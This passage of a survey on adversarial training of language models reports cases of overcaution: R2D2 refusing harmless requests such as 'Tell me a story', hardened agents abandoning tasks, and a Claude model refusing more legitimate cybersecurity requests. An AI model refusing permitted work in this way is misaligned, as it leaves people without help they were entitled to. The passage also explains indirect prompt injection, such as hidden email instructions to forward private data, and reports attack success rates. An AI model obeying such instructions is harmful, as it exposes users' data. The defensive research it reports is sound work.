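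Later work has kept the embedding attack but changed other parts of the training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the training examples on which the attack does the most damage. Lee and colleagues do roughly the opposite to counter robust overfitting in image classifiers, by softening the labels of the hardest images.

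### Perturbing internal activations

Adversarial training can also perturb activations, the values that a model computes between its layers, which may represent more abstract features than embeddings do. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, run PGD on the activations at four layers, each with its own $\ell_2$ budget. They perturb only the positions in the user's request and search for changes that make the harmful answer more likely.

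Their Llama-3-8B results compare ordinary refusal training, which uses safe and harmful answers but no attack, with a version that adds both embedding and activation perturbations. The averages here are over six kinds of attack, including plain harmful requests:

| | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attack success | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
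| Most successful attack | 48.8% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Relative training computation | – | 1 | 9 |

The perturbations stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that still succeeded after refusal training, but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. Because this version also perturbs embeddings, the table doesn't show how much perturbing the activations contributes. On the same scale of computation, R2D2 used 6,558 for the older Llama-2-7B. The measured difference in GPU hours was smaller, a factor of about 36. Sheshadri and colleagues still found attacks by hand that made the trained Llama-3 model comply.

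### Keeping the model helpful

Without the term for ordinary helpfulness, a chat model could become safe by refusing everything. Sheshadri and colleagues tried two versions of this term. One mixes in training on harmless conversations, as CAT does. The other penalises the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on those conversations, and it generally worked better. So even direct adversarial training of chat models often includes a regularisation penalty, though it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour rather than to resist attacks.

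R2D2 refused too many harmless requests, even though its training objective included a helpfulness term. Xhonneux and colleagues tested it on 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, like its harmful training examples, and it often refused them, including "Tell me a story". It had learned to react partly to the grammar of a request. CAT refused far fewer of these requests, although its safe answer in training was always the same short apology.

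Standard tests missed this problem because researchers had tested safety with the fixed format that chat models expect, which marks who is speaking, but had tested general knowledge without it. A model can refuse nearly everything in a real conversation and still score well on a multiple-choice test that omits this format. The side effects also vary between models. Llama-2-7B originally answered 97.6% of harmless requests, compared with 93.6% after refusal training and 96.2% after Sheshadri and colleagues' full method.

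Xhonneux and colleagues found the familiar trade-off between robustness and usefulness when they varied CAPO's settings. Larger perturbation budgets and smaller values of $\beta$ made the model more robust but less useful, and at one extreme it was robust but useless.

### Hidden instructions and Gemini

In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user attacks an agent by placing instructions in material it reads. If an email contains an instruction to forward private data, for example, the agent may follow it, because current models don't reliably separate instructions from the material they are working on. Even a model that behaves well towards its user can fail, since the hidden instruction may look like a legitimate request.

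Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 against such attacks:

1. They wrote a large set of realistic conversations with different tools, histories and kinds of private data.
2. Automated attack programs added hidden instructions, and the team kept those that worked.
3. For each one, they generated a safe response, in which the model ignores the hidden instruction and completes the user's task.

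The model then trained on these responses, with additional reinforcement learning. The correct behaviour is to carry on, so a model can't succeed by refusing. The safe responses came from a model that had received a written warning about private data, so they stayed close to its normal style, which reduced the risk of damaging other abilities. The supervised stage used a fixed set of attacks, whereas PGD training generates new ones for the current weights.

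These are the success rates of three automated attacks that the team optimised separately against each model. The email tool appeared in training and the calendar tool did not:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

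The average fell from 89% to 42%, and by about 47 points for each tool, so the protection extended to a tool outside the training data. But it varied widely by attack, nearly eliminating Beam Search, which produces random-looking text, and hardly affecting TAP, which writes natural sentences, in the calendar test.

Gemini 2.5 also differs from 2.0 in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The training is still a likely cause of most of the drop, because Shi and colleagues had seen no comparable improvement as earlier versions without adversarial training became more capable. More capable models were sometimes easier to attack because they followed instructions better. The researchers noticed no loss of general ability after the training.

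Attackers who adapt to a defence generally succeed more often than results on fixed test sets suggest. On a fixed set of 1,799 attacks made for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%, which would have made the model look much safer.

In the hardest case, the TAP attack in the calendar test, a simple written warning placed after the untrusted data reduced attack success more than adversarial training did. TAP's success rate was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. The warning has a drawback, because it tells the model not to reveal private information even when the user wants to share it. Shi and colleagues treat adversarial training as one layer of protection among several.

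### Results from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a language model trained to attack other models. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning at the same time as a varied group of defending models, so each side kept adapting to the other. This is closer to PGD training than training on a fixed collection of attacks would be. OpenAI then used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed one-sixth as often on a direct prompt-injection benchmark as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier.

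gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* gives GPT-5.6's failure rate on GPT-Red's own direct injections as 0.05%. That is a test against the attacker used in training, and OpenAI acknowledges that attacks spread over several messages or hidden in images still need human testers. For GPT-6 Sol, in October 2026, OpenAI reported 99.99% robustness to direct injections and 97.13% to indirect ones, as Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, notes. About one indirect attack in 35 therefore succeeded, and indirect attacks are the ones that matter for an agent reading other people's documents.

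Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by the company Gray Swan. In coding tasks, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). These figures, like OpenAI's, come from successive models that differ in many ways, so they do not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

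An attack's success can depend more on the setting than on the model. VentureBeat quotes results for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost always succeed, so some of the test cases must be much harder to break than others.

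Greater caution can still lead a model to refuse legitimate requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refused malicious coding requests more reliably, but it also refused more legitimate requests related to cybersecurity. Some other part of its training could have caused these extra refusals.

### More attacks or more kinds of attack

A larger collection of training attacks doesn't necessarily give a better defence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a November 2026 experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two automated attack tools on the small model Qwen3-4B, retrained a copy on each tool's successful attacks, and tested both copies with three new attacks:

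| Training attacks from | Successful attacks collected | Practice tasks broken | Worst result after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PISmith | 7,132 | 68.75% | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 33.39% | 27.5% |

The copy trained on more attacks was easier to hijack. The last column covers only 40 tasks, chosen because they were easy to break, so the difference of 19 tasks against 11 could partly be chance. But the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups tested. The researchers attribute this to the tools repeatedly rewording a few successful techniques, so that thousands of examples added little variety.

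The adversarial training system PIPETTE rewards its attacking tool for finding techniques it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, because agents hardened in the usual way can learn to abandon the task whenever something looks suspicious, a form of over-refusal. After this training, existing attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and attacks that adapted over about 250 attempts succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. Without attacks, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its tasks, up from 61.86% before retraining.
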